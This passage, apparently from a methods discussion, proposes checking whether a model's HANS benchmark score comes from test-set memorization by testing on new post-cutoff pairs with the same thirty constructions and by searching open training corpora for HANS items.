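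A cleaner check would use pairs written after a model's training cutoff, with the same thirty constructions but new templates and vocabulary. If the model scored as well on these as on HANS, memorization of the test set could not explain its HANS result. For models with open training data, researchers could also search the corpus for HANS pairs and compare accuracy on the pairs that appear there with accuracy on the rest.
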